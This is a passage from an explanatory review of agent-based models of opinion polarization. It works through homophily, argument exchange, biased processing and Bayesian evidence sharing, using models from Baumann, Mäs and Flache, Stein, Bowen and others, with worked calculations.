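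Other simulations suggest that recommenders can contribute less to polarization than their users do. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of agents who were influenced more by opinions similar to their own. When this bias was strong, polarization grew less with any of the recommenders than on a fixed network without one, apparently because recommendations exposed agents to more diverse contacts. *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks* reports that personalized recommendations caused a small but statistically significant increase in polarization among Bayesian agents. A recommender's effect thus depends on the network it starts from, how agents treat what they hear, and what they would have done without it.

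### A model in which opinions leave the center

The rewiring and feed models above mostly have agents copy or average, so they explain separation better than extremity. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, combined homophily with a directional update. The opinion xᵢ of agent i can be any number, and its sign gives the side the agent favors. It changes at the rate

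dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(t) tanh(αxⱼ).

The term −xᵢ pulls the agent back toward neutral, so an agent that hears nobody gradually loses its opinion. Aᵢⱼ(t) is 1 if agent i hears agent j at time t and 0 otherwise. K is the strength of social influence.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1. It makes all partners push toward their own side and limits how hard an extreme partner can push. The parameter α, which Baumann and colleagues call the controversialness of the issue, sets how strongly a moderate partner pushes. A partner with an opinion of 0.2 pushes with a strength of about 0.01 if α is 0.05, but about 0.54 if α is 3.

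The model represents partner selection with Aᵢⱼ(t). Agents differ in activity, the chance that they initiate contact at a given step. An agent that initiates contact chooses m others by the distance rule with exponent β and influences all of them. Each of them influences that agent in return with probability r. Baumann and colleagues used 1,000 agents, m = 10 and r = 0.5, and most of their agents rarely initiated contact.

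Whether opinions leave the center depends on a balance between fading and influence. Near zero, tanh(αx) is almost equal to αx. Let ⟨a⟩ be the average activity. If agents choose partners at random, an agent hears m⟨a⟩ others per step on average because they contacted it, and another rm⟨a⟩ because they replied. If everyone holds the same small opinion x, the equation becomes

dx/dt = [αK(1 + r)m⟨a⟩ − 1]x.

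The opinion fades if the bracket is negative and grows if it is positive. Setting the bracket to zero gives the threshold

α_c ≈ 1 / [(1 + r)Km⟨a⟩].

With Baumann and colleagues' settings, ⟨a⟩ is about 0.041, and for K = 3 the threshold for α is about 0.54. Their simulations match this. At α = 0.05, all opinions converged to zero, even with homophily (β = 2). At α = 3, opinions moved far from zero, and the whole population went to one side without homophily (β = 0) but split into two camps with β = 3. The threshold formula assumes that agents choose partners at random, but it still predicted the transition well under moderate homophily.

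In this model, influence on a controversial issue pushes opinions away from neutral, and homophily allows them to go in opposite directions. Two camps still emerged when Baumann and colleagues shifted the starting opinions from between −1 and 1 to between −0.1 and 1.9, so the split did not depend on a balanced start.

For moderate values of β, the two camps are temporary. Contacts between them are rare, but eventually the whole population ends up on one side. The average lifetime of the split increases at least exponentially with β, until it is too long to simulate. A modeler who stops the simulation early could mistake a temporary split for a permanent one. Modelers can distinguish the two by running the simulation longer or checking whether contact between the camps is still possible.

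The model's tanh term assumes that agreement makes agents more extreme, but the model has no arguments or signals to explain why. Two agents can also keep reinforcing each other forever without any new information, whereas Stein and colleagues' agents stop once they hold the same signals. The model is therefore better suited to studying the consequences of reinforcement than its causes.

### Similarity in fixed traits

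People also sort by traits that conversation doesn't change, such as age or ethnicity. A modeler can include these by calculating similarity as an average over the traits and the belief. For example, suppose an agent has a belief of 0.8 and the average covers two traits and the belief. One possible partner has the same belief and both traits, for a similarity of 1. Another shares one trait and has a belief of 0.5, which gives (1 + 0 + 0.7)/3, or 0.57. A third shares neither trait and has a belief of 0.2, which gives 0.13. At h = 4, the agent's chances of hearing them are 91, 9 and 0.03 percent.

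A group has a strong faultline when several traits divide it along the same line, for instance if all its older members are engineers and all its younger members are designers. If beliefs also divide along that line, the two sides almost never hear each other directly. Arguments can still pass between them through someone who shares a trait with each side, such as a young engineer, if the group had one.

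Fixed traits can also keep agents in contact. Under the standard rule, two agents with beliefs of 0 and 1 have a similarity of 0 and never meet. If they share both traits in the three-part score, their similarity is 0.67, the minimum for any pair that shares both. Traits therefore support the loop when agents who share them also hold similar beliefs, and weaken it when those agents disagree.

*Effect of Network Homophily and Partisanship on Social Media* (2026) uses political identity as the fixed trait. Each of 196 agents is conservative or liberal and has ten lifestyle preferences, such as a favorite type of music, with ten options for each. An agent picks one of the eight accounts it follows using the standard selection formula, then copies one of that account's preferences. Alignment, the outcome measure, is the share of preferences that agents with the same politics have in common minus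 the share for agents with different politics.

| Political partisanship | Alignment when agents replace contacts at random | Alignment when agents drop dissimilar contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Extreme | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.14 |

Homophily in the network produced alignment among moderates but prevented it among extreme partisans. The thresholds for dropping a contact explain much of the reversal. A typical moderate keeps a contact with the same politics if they share one of the ten preferences, the number expected by chance at the start, while a typical extreme partisan requires four. Extreme partisans therefore gather in small circles whose members agree on nearly everything, and lifestyles differ between circles even on the same political side. However, a single parameter sets the weight of politics, the selection exponent and the threshold, so the simulation cannot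 show which is responsible.

Where people live can also limit whom they hear. In *How, when and where can Spatial Segregation Induce Opinion Polarization?*, Feliciani, Flache and Tolsma (2017) placed 6,400 agents from two equal groups on a grid with low, medium or high residential segregation. Each agent interacted with randomly chosen neighbors, and similarity determined how strongly a neighbor influenced it. In one version of the model, agents shifted their opinions away from those of neighbors who were too different. Going from low to high segregation in this version reduced the polarization index, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.478, because fewer agents lived near the other group. In the other version, agents exchanged arguments, and the same change raised the index by only 0.004.

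The second result is surprising if segregation is supposed to drive the loop. Feliciani and colleagues suspect that their large population is the reason, since many exchanges must shift opinions in consistent directions before whole groups move apart. They note that even an earlier argument model with only 20 agents needed several thousand interactions to polarize strongly. The starting opinions may also matter, because they were random and unrelated to group membership. An agent surrounded by its own group was therefore no more likely to start out among agents that agreed with it. Segregation by a trait starts the loop only to the extent that the trait predicts belief.

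Homophily based on traits can even be useful. *Talk Less to Strangers* (2024) simulates teams of six agents, split into two groups of three, that must choose the best of three options. Each group starts out favoring a different inferior option, and its members all know the same three arguments for that option. Each argument for the best option is known to only one agent. Agents take turns passing one argument to a teammate, and the discussion ends when everyone prefers the same option.

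Homophily in this model ranges from 0 to 1. A sender picks someone from the other group 60 percent of the time when homophily is 0 and about 7 percent when it is 0.9. In simulations of 5,000 teams per setting, the effect of homophily depended on the task.

| Task | Best option chosen without homophily | Best option chosen with high homophily |
|---|---|---|
| One group has enough arguments to find the best option alone | 51% | 71% |
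| Neither group can find it alone | 34% | 40% |
| One group starts out favoring the best option | 95% | 88% |

Without homophily, one group often persuaded the other to accept the second-best option before the scattered arguments had come up. With homophily, the disagreement lasted longer, which gave one group time to discover the best option and convince the other. Homophily helped only because teams stopped once they agreed. Otherwise, every team would eventually have shared all its arguments and found the best option.

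Stein and colleagues found, by contrast, that homophily made their agents' beliefs less accurate on average. The results probably differ partly because the two models use different kinds of similarity. In the team model, homophily depends on group membership, which never changes, so agents' chance of hearing from the other group stays the same however far opinions diverge. In Stein and colleagues' model, homophily depends on belief, so disagreement reduces contact, and agents with wrong beliefs become less likely to hear the evidence that would correct them.

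## Running the argument-exchange model

In Mäs and Flache's model, agents pass each other single arguments and choose partners by the standard rule, both described above. The rules are simple enough to follow by hand, so a reader can check the usual explanation of the results against them.

### The rules

Before a run, the modeler creates P arguments for a position (pro) and C arguments against it (con), and gives each agent S of them. An agent's opinion is again the average of its arguments, counted as +1 or −1. The agent also ranks its arguments by how recently it heard them. This order determines which argument the agent forgets next but doesn't affect its opinion.

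The program then repeats the following event:

1. It picks an agent at random.
2. It picks a partner for that agent by the standard rule, with homophily strength h. Because opinions run from −1 to +1, similarity is 1 minus half the distance between them.
3. It picks one of the partner's S arguments at random.
4. The agent puts this argument at the top of its list. If the argument is new to the agent, the one at the bottom drops out.
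5. The program recalculates the agent's opinion. The partner's opinion stays the same.

Suppose an agent's list, from newest to oldest, is pro 4, con 2, pro 9, pro 1, con 7, pro 3. Its opinion is +0.33. If it hears con 5, it forgets pro 3 and becomes neutral, with three arguments on each side. If it instead hears con 7, which it already knows, its opinion does not change, but con 7 moves to the top of the list, so the agent will remember it for longer.

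### Why a run can end in only two ways

Mäs and Flache show that the model has two kinds of absorbing state. One is full consensus, in which all agents hold the same S arguments, so they can only tell each other what they already know. The shared opinion can be extreme, moderate or neutral. Equal opinions alone don't make a consensus absorbing, because agents who hold different arguments can still change each other's opinions.

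The other is a full split, in which some agents hold only pro arguments and the rest hold only con arguments. Agents at opposite poles have a similarity of 0, so they never choose each other. Agents at the same pole have no counterarguments to pass on.

Consensus and a full split are the only final states. If even one agent still holds arguments on both sides, its similarity to every other agent is above 0. Each of the others could therefore choose it S times in a row and hear a different argument each time, after which everyone would hold the same list. This is extremely unlikely over any short period but always possible, so a run that continues long enough will end in one of the two final states. Moderate clusters like those in bounded-confidence models therefore cannot last in this model.

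Without homophily (h = 0), consensus is the only possible final state, because agents at opposite poles are as likely to choose each other as anyone else. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) compares a simplified version of the model without homophily to a voter model, in which agents copy one another at random until they are all alike. In the simplified version, agents copy each argument separately, and the whole population ends up with the same set of arguments.

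### A run that starts in agreement

In their illustrative run, Mäs and Flache gave each of 100 agents five pro and five con arguments, drawn at random from 30 on each side. Every agent therefore started with an opinion of exactly 0, but based on different arguments. In an averaging model, opinions would never change from this start. Adding negative influence would not change them either, since it requires some initial disagreement.

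With h = 9, opinions had spread almost evenly over the whole scale after about 10,000 events, or 100 updates per agent. Two peaks were visible after about 15,000 events. After about 30,000, nearly all agents were at −1 or +1, in two groups of roughly equal size.

At this value of h, agents interact with partners who hold a range of nearby opinions, but almost never with those whose opinions are distant. Mäs and Flache describe contact between agents with different opinions as extremely unlikely, but by the selection formula that is true only of distant opinions. Swapping one argument for its opposite moves an opinion by 0.2, and an agent is still 39 percent as likely to choose a given partner at that distance as one who shares its opinion exactly. When one agent is neutral and the other is at a pole, the figure is 0.2 percent.

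Mäs and Flache chose these settings because they expected a strong tendency to split. The run shows that a split can develop from complete agreement, but a single run cannot show how often this happens.

### How much homophily a split needs

The simulations varied h from 0 to 8, with 500 runs at each value. Each run had 20 agents, about the size of a school class or work team. There were 20 arguments on each side. Each agent remembered six arguments in total, in line with research suggesting that people can keep four to seven pieces of information in mind. Starting opinions were spread evenly over the scale.

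Every run with homophily strength h below 3 ended in consensus. At h = 3, one run in 500 ended in a full split, and the share rose with each further increase in h. Splits could still be possible at lower values, since seeing none in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent. Weak homophily did not produce temporary splits either. When h was below 4, polarization rose only slightly above its starting level at any point in a run. Mäs and Flache also varied the number of agents, the number of arguments and the length of memory, and no combination they tried produced a stable split with h below 2.

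The selection formula helps explain why the change happens around these values. Suppose the 20 agents have formed two camps of ten. The table gives the share of an agent's meetings with the other camp when each agent holds four arguments for its own side and two for the other, and when each holds five and one.

| h | Four against two (opinions of −0.33 and +0.33) | Five against one (opinions of −0.67 and +0.67) |
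|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 27% |
| 3 | 25% | 4% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 4% | 0.02% |

At h = 3, camps that reach ±0.67 are fairly well separated, but they rarely get that far because, while they are still moderate, a quarter of all meetings are with the other side. At h = 8, the camps are nearly separate from the start.

With weaker homophily, the splits that did occur also took longer. Counterarguments from the other camp slow each camp's move toward the extremes. This delay makes splits rare under moderate homophily, because it gives more time for enough counterarguments to arrive and bring the whole population back together.

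Longer memory also makes a split less likely. Mäs and Flache point out that an agent needs at least S further meetings to forget a counterargument it has just heard. When S is large, an agent that has left a pole stays moderate for longer and is more likely to meet an agent from the other side again.

Polarization also depends on how many arguments each agent holds (S), because a larger S makes each change in opinion smaller. In the version by Pedraza and colleagues, in which agents forget arguments at random, an agent with a share a of pro arguments that meets a partner with a share b changes its own share by (b − a)/S on average. Doubling S halves this pull toward the partner. It also halves the size of each random change, which cuts the variance added per meeting to a quarter, so the pull becomes stronger relative to chance. For populations that start out balanced, they calculate that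 any homophily is enough to produce two peaks when agents hold two arguments. The homophily exponent must exceed about 0.71 with three arguments and about 1.33 with four, and with infinitely many arguments only consensus is possible.

Mäs and Flache doubt that real homophily is strong enough for their model to explain trends such as growing American divisions over abortion or the Iraq war. They suggest that people may also disregard arguments that contradict their opinion, which could make up for weaker homophily.

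### Do like-minded agents make each other more extreme?

In Mäs and Flache's verbal explanation, like-minded partners mostly give each other arguments that strengthen their shared leaning. The calculations below test this using the model's rules, not reported simulations.

Two agents each hold four pro and two con arguments. For now, we assume that the argument passed is always new to the receiver and that the receiver forgets one of its old arguments at random, as in the model by Pedraza and colleagues. Steps up and down are then equally likely, since a step up has a probability of 2/3 × 1/3 and a step down 1/3 × 2/3, both 2/9.

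The agent hears twice as many pro arguments as con arguments, as in the verbal explanation. But it also has twice as many pro arguments to forget, and the two effects cancel out.

When agents already hold some of the arguments they receive, they are slightly more likely to become more moderate than more extreme, because an argument for their own side is more likely to be a repeat. Suppose both agents drew their arguments at random from 20 on each side. The receiver then has a 4 in 20 chance of already holding a pro argument from the partner, and a 2 in 20 chance for a con argument. The probability of a step up falls to 17.8 percent, and that of a step down falls only to 20 percent.

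Under the simplified rule, agreement doesn't strengthen an agent's leaning, so the split must arise in another way. An agent that always meets partners with its own opinion moves up and down at random until it reaches a pole, and its initial leaning affects which one it reaches. If it starts with four pro and two con arguments, it ends at the pro pole two times out of three and at the con pole otherwise.

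Chance thus spreads opinions out, even among agents that start at neutral. Once agents have drifted apart, strong homophily stops them from pulling each other back and makes lost counterarguments hard to recover, so the population gradually collects at the two ends of the opinion scale.

This account fits the simulation results as well as the verbal one does, including the two groups of similar size that emerged from a neutral start. But it changes how to read the third link of the loop, because in this model conversation among like-minded agents lets opinions become extreme without pushing them there. A modeler who wants agreement itself to reinforce opinions has to change a rule.

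### What the agents forget

In the actual model, agents forget their oldest argument instead of a random one, so the direction of the next step depends on the agent's recent history. In the earlier example, an agent with four pro and two con arguments hears a new argument from a partner with the same mix. If the agent's oldest argument is a con argument, its opinion rises with a probability of 2/3 and otherwise stays the same. If its oldest argument is a pro argument, its opinion falls with a probability of 1/3 and otherwise stays the same.

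Forgetting the oldest argument gives opinions some momentum. An agent whose partners have recently become more favorable tends to have con arguments at the bottom of its list, and its opinion keeps becoming more favorable as these drop out. The momentum ends once the list has turned over completely and consists of the last six different arguments the agent heard. If its partners all hold four pro arguments and two con arguments, the agent will then hold slightly fewer than four pro arguments on average, since repeats are more common on the pro side. Forgetting therefore moves an agent's opinion toward those of its partners, but not past them.

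If agents forget nothing, each new argument lengthens the list. Our agent at +0.33 moves to +0.43 if it hears a new pro argument and to +0.14 if it hears a new con argument. It is twice as likely to hear the pro argument, but that argument moves it half as far, so the average change is again zero. Most conversations between like-minded agents now make them a little more extreme, and a few make them much more moderate.

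The long-run outcome is very different, though. An agent that starts with at least one argument on each side can never reach a pole. As long as arguments keep circulating, every agent eventually learns all of them. If each side has the same number of arguments, every agent ends up neutral.

Mäs and Flache used a version without forgetting to derive predictions for their laboratory experiment. To make a temporary split possible, they gave all agents on a side the same single counterargument, so that only supporting arguments could be new. The opinion of an agent with two supporting arguments and one opposing argument moves from 0.33 to 0.5 after one new argument and to 0.6 after two. This reinforcement depends on how the modelers distributed the arguments.

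A third possibility is for agents to forget their weakest argument. In *Polarizing crowds* (Barrera Lemarchand, Semeshenko and colleagues, 2020), arguments differ in strength, and both partners discard their weakest one after each exchange. Agents with a clear leaning always pass on the strongest argument for their own side that the partner lacks. Two such agents on the same side cannot moderate each other, so this model does contain the third link.

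The model produced only consensus when agents chose partners at random and accepted all arguments. If there were fewer arguments than agents, the consensus was usually moderate, because the strongest arguments on both sides were present from the start and survived. If there were many more arguments than agents, some strong arguments were missing, and the group often agreed on one side. Splits became common only after Barrera Lemarchand and colleagues added homophily or made agents ignore arguments against their own position. Readers can experiment with argument strength using the published code of *The role of argument strength and informational biases in polarization*, which extends Mäs and Flache's model.

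### Biased agents and fixed networks

Mäs and Flache's suggestion that people disregard opposing arguments is an example of biased processing, which Fu and Zhang (2016) built into an argument model in *Opinion formation and bi-polarization with biased assimilation and homophily*. When an agent hears an argument, it draws one at random from its own list and accepts the new argument only if both are on the same side. It then discards an argument at random.

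For two agents with four pro and two con arguments, this rule gives a 12.7 percent chance of a step up and a 6.3 percent chance of a step down, so agreement now makes agents more extreme on average. In Fu and Zhang's simulations, populations settled much faster with the bias than without it. According to *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022), even a small bias of a related kind makes a moderate consensus unstable.

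Fu and Zhang also placed their agents on networks, including the karate club network, which records friendships among 34 members of a club at an American university in the 1970s. Each agent chose a partner from among its friends with probability proportional to exp(−β × distance). Here β plays the role of h, and for small distances it has about the same effect as an h twice as large.

Fu and Zhang started each agent at neutral with 60 arguments and ran each setting 100 times. Without biased processing, every run with β up to 3 ended in consensus, and splits appeared at higher values. Mäs and Flache saw their first split at h = 3, equivalent to a β of about 1.5. The threshold was probably higher in Fu and Zhang's model because its agents held much longer lists of arguments. At moderate values such as β = 5, adding some bias made splits far more common. At β = 12 it made little difference,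 because homophily was already strong enough to cause splits on its own.

The exponential rule never reduces the chance of a meeting to zero, so unbiased agents at opposite poles can still exchange arguments if they are connected. A full split among them lasts a long time but is not permanent. A full split among biased agents is permanent because those at opposite poles reject everything they hear from each other.

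In a population of 100 biased agents where anyone could meet anyone, only 2 of 100 runs split at β = 0, but nearly all did at β = 3 and above. Fu and Zhang then used a small-world network, in which agents are tied mainly to their neighbors and to a few distant agents. With 12 ties per agent and a fifth of the ties redirected at random, all runs split at β = 2 and above, and many did even at β = 0. Splits became rarer when agents had more ties or when a larger share of ties led to distant agents.

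Limited contact can therefore partly replace homophily. However, Fu and Zhang assumed full biased processing in all the simulations on these last two kinds of network, so the results do not show that network structure alone would split a population of agents that accept arguments from both sides equally. The thesis chapter *Argument Exchange and Demographic Faultlines* gives some reason to doubt that it would, because in its argument model even a very strong faultline polarized opinions only in groups whose members tended to choose similar partners.

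### Several issues at once

People rarely argue about one issue in isolation, and the same fact can bear on several. Banisch and Olbrich extended the model to cover multiple issues. Each agent believes or disbelieves each fact on a list. For each issue, a fact can count in favor, count against or be irrelevant. All agents agree on what the facts imply and can differ only in which ones they believe. A threshold replaces the selection exponent, so agents exchange beliefs only if their opinions are close enough.

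In the main simulations, 1,000 agents considered two issues. Six facts were relevant to each issue, three in favor and three against, so opinions ranged from −3 to +3. In one version, four of the facts were relevant to both issues but in opposite directions. Banisch and Olbrich compare this to a debate over public investment in coal and in renewable energy, where a reason to support one is often a reason to oppose the other.

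The overlap restricts which combinations of opinions are possible. An agent at +3 on the first issue believes all three facts in its favor and none of those against it. Two of the facts it believes count against the second issue, and two of the facts it rejects count in favor of it. So its opinion on the second issue must be between −3 and −1, whether or not it believes the remaining two facts.

Banisch and Olbrich began by letting only the first issue affect who talked to whom. With a threshold of 2 or less, the population split into two camps on that issue and, somewhat less sharply, on the second. A single contentious question can thus create two camps that also disagree about related questions. With a threshold of 3, opinions moved toward a moderate consensus.

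Two camps formed even with a threshold of 0, when agents listened only to others with exactly the same opinion on the first issue. In an averaging model, no opinion would change at this threshold. In the argument-exchange model, two agents with the same opinion may believe different facts, so they can still change each other's opinions.

The result changed when agents considered their total distance on both issues. In a version where two facts counted in the same direction for both issues, low thresholds produced several groups arranged around an empty center, including some that favored one issue and opposed the other. Higher thresholds produced two camps, one in favor of both issues and one opposed to both. When agents listened to anyone who agreed with them about one particular fact, the population generally did not polarize.

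The alignment between issues follows from the links that Banisch and Olbrich built into the model. The simulations cannot show which real issues people will connect, but they predict that opinions should align most strongly where the same arguments apply to both issues, which researchers could check. An online version of the model lets users change the links and vary them between groups of agents.

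Some of the splits were temporary. With a threshold of 4 on total distance, two camps were clearly visible after 500 steps, but enough agents remained in between to carry arguments from one side to the other. After 3,000 steps, opinions were distributed much as they had been at the start, when the population began to move apart, but now it was heading for consensus. Agents had come to believe different combinations of facts, which a survey of their opinions alone would not have shown.

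## Running the evidence-exchange model with Bayesian agents

In Mäs and Flache's model, conversation between like-minded agents only lets opinions drift to the extremes. In the model by Stein and colleagues, it pushes them there, because agents add each new signal to the ones they already hold and forget nothing. These agents have no motive to mislead anyone. They try to work out which of two answers is true, share their best evidence, including some against their own view, and update by Bayes' rule. Stein and colleagues describe the simulation as a thought experiment and argue that if unlimited exchange can harm a population like this, it could well harm real people too.

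### What happens in one step

The true answer is A. All 100 agents start at 0.5, and each then receives one signal. Most signals are weak. Their qualities lie between 0.5 and 1 and average 0.59, and only about one in twenty is above 0.7. Stein and colleagues compare a signal to a reading from an instrument of known accuracy. Even a good instrument sometimes gives a wrong reading, so some agents lean towards B after their first signal through bad luck. These agents form Group B, and those whose first signal points to A form Group A.

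At every step, the following happens for each agent:

1. The program picks a partner for the agent by the standard rule.
2. The partner divides up to k signals between A and B in proportion to its own belief, and passes on the best ones it holds for each.
3. The agent ignores the signals it already has and updates on the rest.
4. The program recalculates all similarities from the new beliefs and uses them to pick the next partners.

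These steps correspond to the four links of the loop. Suppose k is 4 and the partner holds four signals for A, with qualities 0.70, 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54, and two for B, with qualities 0.64 and 0.53. Its belief in A is 0.75, so it passes on its three best signals for A and its best one for B. A receiver that held one average signal for A moves from 0.59 to 0.80, above the partner's own 0.75. A receiver that held one average signal for B moves from 0.41 to 0.66, so it now favors A. A large k can make like-minded agents very confident, but it also makes a single meeting with an agent on the other side more persuasive.

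The sender's confidence creates a second feedback because it sets the mix of evidence the sender shares. With k = 10, a sender at 0.6 offers six signals for A and four for B, and a sender at 0.9 offers nine and one. At 0.99, the share for B is a tenth of a signal, so the sender offers little or no evidence for B. The one-sided mix makes partners more confident in turn, even if nobody changes partners. This feedback does not split the population by itself. It also operates at h = 0, where agents with a high k still converge on the truth because Group B receives plenty of evidence from Group A.

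### One hundred signals, pooled and sorted

The effect of homophily is easiest to calculate if every signal has the average quality. Of 100 signals of quality 0.59, 59 point to A and 41 to B on average. For an agent that holds all 100, the 41 signals for B cancel 41 of the signals for A, leaving 18 for A. Their combined log-odds are 18 × 0.364, or 6.55, so the agent's belief in A is 0.9986. If every agent receives every signal, they all become almost certain of the truth.

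Now suppose agents hear only from those whose first signal agreed with theirs. Group A pools 59 signals for A, and Group B pools 41 signals for B. The log-odds of A in Group B are −14.9, so its members put the chance of A at about one in three million. Thirteen signals would have been enough to make them 99 percent sure of B. Everyone would have reached the truth by pooling all the signals, but the agents instead form two extremely confident camps, although nobody lied or counted a signal twice.

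Real runs fall between these two cases. The selection formula gives the chance that an agent's first partner comes from its own group.

| h | Agent in Group A | Agent in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 40% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% |
| 4 | 76% | 60% |
| 10 | 91% | 83% |

Group B is smaller, so its members hear from the other group more often. When h is below about 2, an agent in Group B is more likely to hear a signal for A than one for B, so its first meetings tend to correct its mistake. Above 2, those meetings tend to confirm the mistake, and the fourth link then separates the groups further. The turning point is probably higher in the actual model because many of its signals have qualities near 0.5. The two groups therefore start closer together, and homophily separates them less at first.

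A small k limits the process because senders always pass on their best signals. The same few strong signals circulate, weaker ones stay with their first owners, and like-minded agents soon have nothing new to tell each other. An agent that holds only its own signal of average quality and one strong signal of quality 0.72 for the same side stops at a belief of 0.79.

### What the 70,000 runs showed

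Stein and colleagues tested 70 combinations of h and k, with 1,000 runs of each. A run stopped after 1,000 interactions in which no agent crossed 0.5. This rule can show that agents have stopped changing sides, but not whether a split would last indefinitely. Sample runs with extreme settings ended as follows.

| | Low k | High k |
|---|---|---|
| Low h | Moderate, varied beliefs; moderate accuracy | Agreement on the truth; highest accuracy |
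| High h | Moderate, varied beliefs; moderate accuracy | Two camps at opposite ends; lowest accuracy |

Across all runs, the team measured what share of its possible improvement each agent achieved. An agent that starts at 0.41 can improve by at most 0.59, so if it ends at 0.80, it has achieved 66 percent of that. The next table gives the main regression results. Each number is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when a setting rises by one standard deviation. The last column shows how much the effect of one setting changes as the other rises.

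| Outcome | Capacity (k) | Homophily (h) | Interaction of k and h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in Group A | +0.26 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Average gain in Group B | +0.17 | −0.47 | −0.17 |
| Average gain in the population | +0.22 | −0.34 | −0.16 |
| Gap between the groups' gains | +0.11 | +0.65 | +0.13 |
| Inequality of gains among individuals | −0.28 | +0.38 | +0.17 |

Homophily reduced Group B's gain about three times as much as Group A's, and extra capacity helped Group B less. The regressions on individual agents show the same pattern. Agents that started closer to the truth gained more (coefficient 0.63) and benefited more from extra capacity (interaction coefficient 0.72).

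The interaction also indicates when extra capacity becomes harmful. For Group B, the benefit is 0.17 at average homophily and shrinks by 0.17 for each standard deviation above that, so it reaches zero at one standard deviation above average, or about h = 8 if the tested values of h were evenly spaced. For the whole population the benefit disappears only above h = 9, and for Group A it remains positive throughout the tested range. A straight-line regression is only a rough guide, but it suggests that more exchange usually helped and did harm only under very strong homophily, a narrower result than the title *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* implies.

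Stein and colleagues also point out that, on average, the population gained something even under the worst settings. The 100-signal example shows how this can be true of a split population. With complete sorting, the average belief in A rises from 0.52 to 0.59 because Group A is larger and becomes certain of the truth, even though the other 41 agents become certain of a falsehood. Mean squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, rises from 0.24 to 0.41. By this measure, the population ends up worse off than if every agent had stayed at 0.5, which would have given an error of 0.25. A split can therefore count as a small gain or a large loss, depending on how much weight confident mistakes are given.

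The main results changed little in larger populations or when agents started with several signals instead of one. They also held when senders broadcast to many agents at once, and when agents tended to reject evidence from members of another social group. The effects weakened when signals were better on average, because fewer agents start out wrong and a mistaken group finds it harder to sustain its belief.

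In another check, senders passed on only signals that supported their own belief. The results were again mostly the same, so the split does not depend on senders becoming gradually more one-sided. To test how much the senders' selection contributes, a modeler could make them choose signals at random and see whether the camps still form.

### Correct updating on a filtered sample

Stein and colleagues describe their agents as perfect processors of information. The agents do process each individual signal correctly, because they know its quality and apply Bayes' rule. But they also treat their signals as a random sample of the evidence, when a signal usually reaches an agent because a like-minded partner held it and chose to share it.

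An agent that knew how the program picks partners would update its belief differently. In the first meeting of an agent in Group B at h = 10, again with signals of quality 0.59, its partner agrees with it 83 percent of the time if A is true and 91 percent of the time if B is true, because its own group is then the larger one. Agreement is thus 1.1 times as likely if B is true as if A is true, whereas an agent that takes the signal at face value assumes it is 1.44 times as likely. The agent's belief in B, which starts at 0.59, should change as follows.

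| Partner's signal | Belief in B, taking the signal at face value | Belief in B, allowing for partner selection |
|---|---|---|
| Points to B | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Points to A | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Agreement should move a Bayesian agent only slightly, because the agent expected it. Disagreement should move the agent more than usual, because disagreement is rare under strong homophily and even rarer if the agent is right. Both corrections weaken the feedback loop that drives polarization.

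The confidence of the two camps is another sign that the agents fail to take something into account. If agents weighed everything correctly, those who were 99.9 percent sure would be wrong in about one in a thousand cases over many runs. In the fully sorted population, 41 of 100 agents are wrong despite being more than 99.9 percent sure.

*Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2021) models agents who, in each period, may receive a signal of their own and may hear signals from friends. Some friends share everything, while "dogmatic" friends share only signals for one side. Agents know which friends are dogmatic, so silence from one of them is informative.

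Suppose friends receive a signal 95 percent of the time and signals have a quality of 0.59. If a friend who shares only signals for A says nothing, that friend probably received a signal for B. An agent whose belief in A is 0.5 should therefore lower it to 0.42, almost as far as if the friend had reported that signal. An agent that ignores the silence stays at 0.5.

Bowen and colleagues prove that selective sharing alone does not polarize agents. If agents understand how their friends select what to share, their average belief after one round equals their prior belief, and in the long run they learn the truth, however one-sided their friends are. For polarization to occur in the long run, agents must also underestimate how often their friends have news, so that they infer too little from silence, and the signals must be of low enough quality.

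Even a small underestimate of how often friends receive news can drive agents' beliefs apart. In one simulation, two agents, Alice and Bob, each had 16 friends who shared everything and 40 dogmatic friends. Of the dogmatic friends, 24 of Alice's favored A and 24 of Bob's favored B. Both agents thought their friends received news a tenth less often than they did. Over 300 periods, their beliefs moved far apart on average, while two otherwise identical agents without the misperception both learned the truth.

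The signal quality needed to prevent this rises as an agent's dogmatic friends lean more heavily to one side, and falls as the agent gains friends who share everything. Better signals can increase polarization at first. If most agents are wrong, an improvement that corrects some of them makes the two camps more equal in size. Further improvement then brings everyone to the truth.

The proof does not transfer directly because the two models differ. Agents in Bowen and colleagues' model keep the same friends and receive new signals forever, while those in Stein and colleagues' model change partners and share a fixed stock of 100. The proof still shows which assumption matters in both models, namely that agents neglect how the evidence they hear was selected. Stein and colleagues have shown that exchange can harm agents who evaluate each piece of evidence perfectly, but not that it harms agents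 who also allow for how the evidence reached them.

This makes the model less convincing as an account of ideal reasoners but more realistic as a description of people. Bowen and colleagues review several experiments on the neglect of selection. In one by the economist Benjamin Enke, many participants took a selected sample entirely at face value, even though they had been told exactly how it was selected. Reminders reduced the error without removing it. In another experiment, participants remained too trusting of people who withheld information, even after many rounds of feedback.

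The simplification also has a practical reason. Zollman writes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that a model in which fully Bayesian agents influence each other is possible but extraordinarily difficult. Each agent would need probabilities for every way the information could be distributed and for everything everyone else might say.

Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, treats misperceived selective sharing as a departure from standard Bayesian updating, but shows that some polarization requires no such departure. Suppose two agents consider economic policy and immigration policy, and each issue has a liberal and a conservative answer. One agent gives the liberal answer a probability of 5/8 on both issues, and the other gives it 3/8.

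Both agents then learn from public evidence that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. If the first agent had thought two liberal answers three times as likely as two conservative ones, its probability for the liberal answer rises to 3/4 on each issue. The second agent's beliefs are the mirror image, so its probability falls to 1/4. The agents have moved apart on both issues without any homophily, after seeing the same evidence.

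Shared evidence can drive Bayesian agents apart in this way only if they consider at least two connected issues. Danenberg cites a proof that this cannot happen with a single issue. Stein and colleagues' agents consider only one issue, so their split depends on the camps holding different evidence.

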